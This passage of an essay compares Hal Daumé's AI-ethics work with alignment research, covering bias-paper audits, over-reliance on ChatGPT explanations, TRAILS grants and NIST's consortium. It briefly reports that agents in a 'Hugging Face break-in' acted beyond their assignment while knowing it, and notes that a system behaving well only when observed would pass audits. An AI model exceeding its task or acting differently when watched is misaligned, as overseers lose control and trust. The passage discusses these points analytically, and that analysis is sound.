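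Alignment researchers would recognise this difficulty. Shen and colleagues list several things an AI system might be aligned with, starting with a person's instructions and the intentions behind them. The naked person in the wintry scene fits the instructions but not the intentions. Shen and colleagues trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.

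Many alignment researchers also worry that a system may represent a norm correctly and still not act on it. Shen and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, carefully specifying a system's purpose, from inner alignment, ensuring that the system robustly adopts it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in correctly represented their actions as exceeding their assignment, so more common ground would not have given them new information.

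Most of Daumé's remedies address outer alignment. Consulting communities, letting a machine ask questions and describing a task in more detail are all ways to convey what people expect. His truck-style institutions could do more, because an auditor can catch bad behaviour without knowing what caused it. But an auditor sees only a sample, and a system that behaved well only under observation would pass. Daumé asked how to give machines common ground "in a way they can adhere to", so he saw that conveying a norm is not enough, but he did not go on to discuss a machine that understands a norm and disregards it.

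### Saying what the harm is

Daumé worked on a version of the specification problem before TRAILS existed. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with three other researchers, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. The four searched the field's main archive for papers on bias or fairness up to May 2020, followed the citations and checked the leading conferences. They then recorded the harm that each paper gave as its motivation and the harm that its technique measured or reduced.

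They found that researchers used "racial bias" to mean quite different things. One system might place African American names closer to unpleasant words, which concerns how it represents people in text. Another might rate tweets in African American English as more offensive, which concerns how it treats the people who write them. About a third of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for their work, often discussing system performance instead, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none.

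The largest mismatch concerned what the researchers call allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like credit or jobs unfairly.

| Harm | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers whose technique addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harms of representation | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
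| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Many authors warned about unfair hiring and then measured associations between words. A low score on such a measure is weak evidence about who gets the job. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when a developer trains a system on something easy to specify, such as a rater's approval, instead of what people want.

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also urged researchers to draw on work outside computer science about language and social hierarchy, and to engage with affected communities. The gap of 30 to 4 is too large to blame on a few doubtful classifications, although the counts depend on their own reading of each paper. A researcher might also reasonably study word associations as an early step towards studying hiring. Some later work is closer to what Blodgett and colleagues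 wanted. Madaio's workshops let communities help define the measure, and the more recent résumé paper on Daumé's homepage looks at hiring decisions directly.

### Checking claims with AI's help

Daumé's other study tested whether AI helps people judge what is true. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people online and gave each of them 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16 and showed each group different evidence. Some groups saw explanations from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which drew on the same Wikipedia passages that other participants saw.

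People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation, and people took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. AI's success looks less clear when the claims ChatGPT got right are separated from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
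|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong. They often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people then did worse on the claims ChatGPT had got right. Si and colleagues concluded that reading the passages takes longer but is more reliable.

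The study was small, and the version of ChatGPT it used is long out of date. ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of the claims, so the 35% comes from only about 70 judgements. The study is also uncomfortable for advocates of augmentation, because people who read ChatGPT's explanations did slightly worse than they would have by always agreeing with its verdicts, which were right 78% of the time.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that people will trust AI wisely once they have more information about it, since the explanation was extra information and it made people easier to mislead. This lends some support to the truck example, in which the motorist relies on other people to have checked the driver.

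Alignment researchers study the same question and call it oversight. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, so if raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing one, training will reward the convincing one. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) followed up on the result of Si and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini model. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than people, but people did better on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. So the researchers gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the AI.

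They then varied what the raters saw. Search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made them over-rely on it. With the evidence alone, the combined system reached 91.3%. Once the raters had more practice, however, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence made them worse. Jain and colleagues call this kind of oversight fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction, which brings it close to Daumé's own field.

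*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also reports that AI explanations increased people's reliance on AI answers, compared with giving them only the source document. Participants did not trust the explanations more than the other material, but they did trust the AI that produced the answers more.

Experts seem less easily misled by AI. At the University of Maryland, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teamed 23 experienced trivia players with AI systems in a tournament. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. But most people who ask a chatbot for help have none of these players' advantages. The players knew the game well and answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and the question writers had tried to give each side something the other lacked.

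A broader test was less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about facts, long documents and deception, among other things. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and combining its answers with people's raised this to only 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence was not a reliable guide to which questions these were.

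Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, but they did not get significantly better at catching errors. In another experiment, the AI split each question into parts and passed the low-confidence ones to people. This helped with some factual questions and long documents, but not with detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

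## Where research effort and money should go

Daumé recalled to Roadmap that, as a new professor, he asked a much more senior AI researcher whether to pursue a project far from what everyone else was doing. The researcher told him not to bother with anything a company is doing, because the company will do it faster. An academic should instead do what is interesting or good, "whatever that means". Daumé said he had thought about this advice a lot since. Companies pass over much research because it "doesn't move the bottom line", but he considers a lot of it important.

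### Work that companies leave undone

The advice helps an academic rule projects out, but it is of little use for ranking the rest. Daumé gave Roadmap three responses to present harms, and only one of them, continued research, is mainly a job for universities. A bank that already knows how to test its loan software for bias needs a reason to run the test, perhaps from a regulator, rather than another paper. Someone who puts present harms first could therefore reasonably spend additional money on enforcement.

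The advice doesn't clearly favour AI ethics over AI safety either. Companies do a great deal of alignment research, which might be a reason for academics to leave it to them, but Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds such work, draws the opposite conclusion. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but often have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or a long way off. Daumé's reasoning about the bottom line also applies here, although he was not talking about alignment.

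Daumé seems never to have said publicly how money should be divided between AI ethics and work on existential risk. His view can't be inferred from his doubts about rogue AI, since someone can think a danger is unlikely and still want it studied.

At the language-model conference COLM, researcher Nicholas Carlini called for people who study short-term social problems and people who study long-term existential risks to work together. A 2025 commentary from the Brown University Data Science Institute supported the idea but objected that it assumes the two groups have equal funding and support. It argued that the safety movement is funded by billionaires who benefit from the continued development of language models. If the imbalance is as large as this suggests, splitting new money equally would still leave research on short-term social problems with less. The donors' interests are a reason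 to check which questions they leave out, but not a basis for judging whether the research they fund is sound.

### What TRAILS funds

The seed grants at Daumé's institute, TRAILS, show more concretely what he helps to support. In August 2026 TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026). The money is meant to start new collaborations and produce early results so that the researchers can compete for larger grants elsewhere.

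| Subject | What the researchers plan to do |
|---|---|
| Trust after AI failures | Use reports from a database of AI incidents to study how people's values affect whom they hold responsible, and which explanations rebuild trust |
| Public health workers | Develop a four-course certificate in responsible AI, with students helping to design it |
| How people talk about trust | Analyse open-ended survey answers for signs of confidence, doubt and concern about AI |
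| Autonomous drones | Make the AI that interprets a drone's surroundings faster and more reliable, and test it in simulated hazards |
| Local government | Study how officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., put broad AI principles into practice and involve the public |

Four of the five projects are about people and institutions. The fifth is about drones, an odd subject for an institute whose director would like engineers to stop worrying about autonomous systems, but it treats autonomy as a practical matter. A drone in a city has to cope with changing light and unexpected obstacles, and a slow or wrong prediction could hurt somebody.

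Researchers on the project about failures will test whether explanations suited to a person's worldview do more to rebuild trust than detailed technical information does. But a company could use a persuasive explanation to win back customers without fixing the system. The result would be useful to the public only if people could also find out whether the system deserved their trust.

The previous round was larger. TRAILS (2025) announced seven grants in July of that year, worth just over $750,000 in total. Two of them involved red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. One team was building open-source tools so that outsiders could audit language models for the properties they cared about, and another planned public competitions to find flaws in systems like ChatGPT. Safety researchers use red teaming too, so these two projects come closest to their work.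 Other teams studied:

- what young people and their families need in order to learn about AI
- how well AI systems answer difficult questions about images, compared with skilled people
- how potential jurors judge similarity in copyright cases
- how people used news, social networks and official updates to decide whether to evacuate during the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, and how language models might help

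The remaining 2025 project resembles Daumé's truck example. Zoe Szajnfarber, of George Washington University, observed that rules for AI tend to focus on the model or its data, while more mature fields have different safeguards for different people and levels of a system. She planned to map how several of those fields handle safety and adapt their approach to AI.

As TRAILS and Ventsias describe them, none of the twelve projects is about extinction or an AI system that pursues its own goals. That is weak evidence of how Daumé would rank problems across the whole field, because the institute chooses projects to fit its four research areas and the two rounds total only about 6% of its $20 million federal award. But small grants can lead to bigger ones. A project from the first seed round, on AI tools for improving teaching, eventually led to $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations.

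TRAILS has changed how it describes its purpose. An undated profile by the institute keeps the 2023 wording, in which ethics, human rights and marginalised communities were to replace technological innovation as the main driver of AI. In July 2025, TRAILS instead described moving from AI driven "solely by technological development" to a practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. Both versions include human rights, but the later one omits ethics and marginalised communities and presents innovation as a goal rather than as part of the problem. In its announcement, TRAILS gave no reason for the change.

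The seed grants changed less than the wording might suggest. The 2025 round still paid researchers to involve young people, parents and educators in design, and the 2026 round includes public participation in local government.

### Federal priorities in 2025

Daumé gave his most direct advice about public research money before the institute changed its wording. In a Bluesky post of 5 February 2025, Daumé (2025) addressed fellow academics who sit on grant review panels. With US science funding so uncertain, he hoped they would keep choosing the proposals they thought strongest and not "anticipatorily comply" with directions that nobody had specifically required them to follow.

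This request was narrower than open defiance because it left explicit rules in force. It addressed a weakness of peer review. If reviewers mark down a proposal because they guess that officials will dislike it, the proposal fails without any official rejecting it, and there is no written decision to appeal. Reviewers who follow the advice protect unfashionable research of any kind, including research on existential risk if they judge it strong.

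A month later Daumé compared the old and new research plans for AISIC, NIST's AI safety consortium. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST had asked organisations for expertise in AI safety, fairness, responsible AI, red teaming and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. According to Daumé's post of 4 March 2025, NIST had rewritten the plan in response to executive orders.

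Some of the deletions Daumé listed were AI ethics topics, namely fairness, responsibility and socio-technical work. The new plan also dropped topics related to catastrophic risk, including autonomous replication, control of physical systems, and the radiological and nuclear parts of a category that also covers chemical and biological weapons. It removed "safety" itself, along with watermarking and content authentication, which help people detect deepfakes, one of the misuses that worried him most.

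Critics in both AI ethics and AI safety have complained that attention to one field's problems takes attention away from the other's. In this revision of the plan, both fields lost subjects, and neither gained what the other lost. Ethics and safety researchers may still compete when they apply to the same fund. The immediate effect on budgets is less clear, because consortium members contribute their own expertise, data and models, and deleting a subject from the plan did not by itself cancel anyone's grant.

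Genevieve Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at Berkeley, described a related change in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (2025). Citing a report in Wired, Smith wrote that NIST had told scientists working with the AI Safety Institute to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them. Smith argued that calling fairness research ideological is itself a political stance.

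Smith's evidence included a study of how ChatGPT responds to ten varieties of English. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, its replies to the other varieties were 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content, and showed less comprehension of what the person had written. These results measure how well a product works for different customers, and a government interested in competitiveness has reason to want them. Deciding which differences are unfair, and how much accuracy or money to give up to reduce them, involves values. But removing the subject from a research plan doesn't avoid that decision, because the product will still treat people in one way or another.

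The cuts soon affected Daumé's own research. On 19 April he posted that the National Science Foundation had terminated one of his grants, the first time this had happened to him. The project was working with AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people ask historians questions, and a few other communities to build a tool for volunteer moderators. AskHistorians and thirty other forums then issued a joint statement condemning efforts to undermine scholarly research. Daumé praised the statement, though he hated "how it had to come about".

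This work on augmentation involved the people it affected and had few obvious commercial customers. It is the sort of project he had told Roadmap that academics should take on. The lack of a commercial sponsor can be a good reason for a university to do such work, but it also leaves the work vulnerable when a public funder withdraws.

Daumé has been clearer about the size of the science budget than about how to divide it. In March 2025 he asked why the heads of technology companies, which rely heavily on university graduates, were so quiet about attacks on higher education. At the end of May he called a proposed 75% cut in support for students a "disastrous policy for US science and competitiveness". He also welcomed the Maryland attorney general's part in a lawsuit by sixteen states against the National Science Foundation's changes.

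He had been pessimistic about federal action on AI even before these events. In the Roadmap interview he said President Biden's executive order had surprised him, but carrying it out would take money, which Congress controls. AISIC grew partly out of that order. Its plan changed in 2025 because of a new president's orders, which can redirect an agency's work faster than Congress usually can.

### What became of the consortium

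Outsiders heard little about AISIC for the next year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed AISIC the NIST AI Consortium and said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. By then the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

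Six task groups now divide the work. Three develop draft standards for testing, methods of evaluation and templates for documenting AI systems. A fourth is producing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The fifth, which has "bias" in its name, also covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The sixth restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security.

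Some of the subjects on Daumé's list have returned. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, includes authenticating digital content among the new focus areas, along with cybersecurity and the monitoring of systems after release. NIST's list of the expertise it seeks, updated on 20 October 2026, still omits safety and fairness. It also replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the administration's current name for AI in general.

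| Subject | NIST's notice, November 2023 | Daumé's comparison, March 2025 | The consortium in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fairness, responsible AI, socio-technical methods | Expertise sought | Out | Absent from the list of expertise |
| Authenticating digital content | Planned work | Out | A focus area, according to PolicyRisk |
| Autonomous replication | Not named | Out | Not named in the task groups |
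| Radiological and nuclear risks | Not named | Out | Not named in the task groups |
| Chemical and biological risks | Not named | Not among the deletions | Has its own task group |

Subjects close to national security have the firmest place in the new consortium. They cover part of Daumé's concern about misuse and part of the existential-risk camp's concern about engineered pandemics. The consortium offers less to people who study discrimination. "Trustworthy AI" also no longer appears in the list of expertise, although NIST helps fund an institute with those words in its name.

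A list of topics doesn't fully show what researchers do, and a group on evaluation methods could still measure unfair treatment or dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, said that much of the earlier work would continue and that activity should resume in earnest in August. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the amended agreement limits members to a fixed statement about the consortium and requires them to send NIST any opinion article for review before publication. A member who wanted to publish a comparison like Daumé's would apparently need permission.

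### Grants from the other camp's funders

Private money doesn't closely follow the division between the two communities. Schmidt Sciences lists Daumé under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, without naming a project or an amount. The programme uses the term "trustworthy AI", as TRAILS does, but has a different agenda. It supports technical research on predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Its aims include understanding why systems learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions, and overseeing systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them.

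The grants also differ in size. In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in the lower tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in the upper one. A single grant at the top of the lower tier would be nearly twice the whole TRAILS seed round of 2026. This fits the Brown commentary's complaint about unequal funding, but one comparison isn't enough to establish it. Seed grants are small by design, and the federal award behind TRAILS is larger than any figure stated for either tier.

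Several of the programme's questions are close to ones Daumé has worked on or talked about. One is underspecification, in which many possible solutions satisfy the training objective and the system settles on one the user did not want. His wintry scene has the same structure, although there the user's request is underspecified, not the training objective. Another question is whether tests measure the property they are supposed to measure. Blodgett and colleagues, including Daumé, found that much research on bias fails to do this. The programme also covers how people's own biases affect their oversight of AI, and whether developers can preserve human agency, for instance by measuring how much better a person does with an AI system's help.

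A researcher could work on any of these without believing that AI might kill everyone. A test that measures the wrong thing is a problem for an employer screening résumés and for a laboratory checking whether a model is deceptive, so both have a reason to pay for a better one.

Furong Huang, a Maryland computer scientist and TRAILS member, received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*.

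These awards show that the funders and researchers are interested in some of the same problems, but not that the researchers share the funders' fears. Daumé's place on the Schmidt Sciences list is no evidence that he has changed his mind about extinction. He has disagreed with a funder before. He directs an institute funded by the National Science Foundation, and in 2025 he publicly criticised the foundation's plans and welcomed a lawsuit against it.
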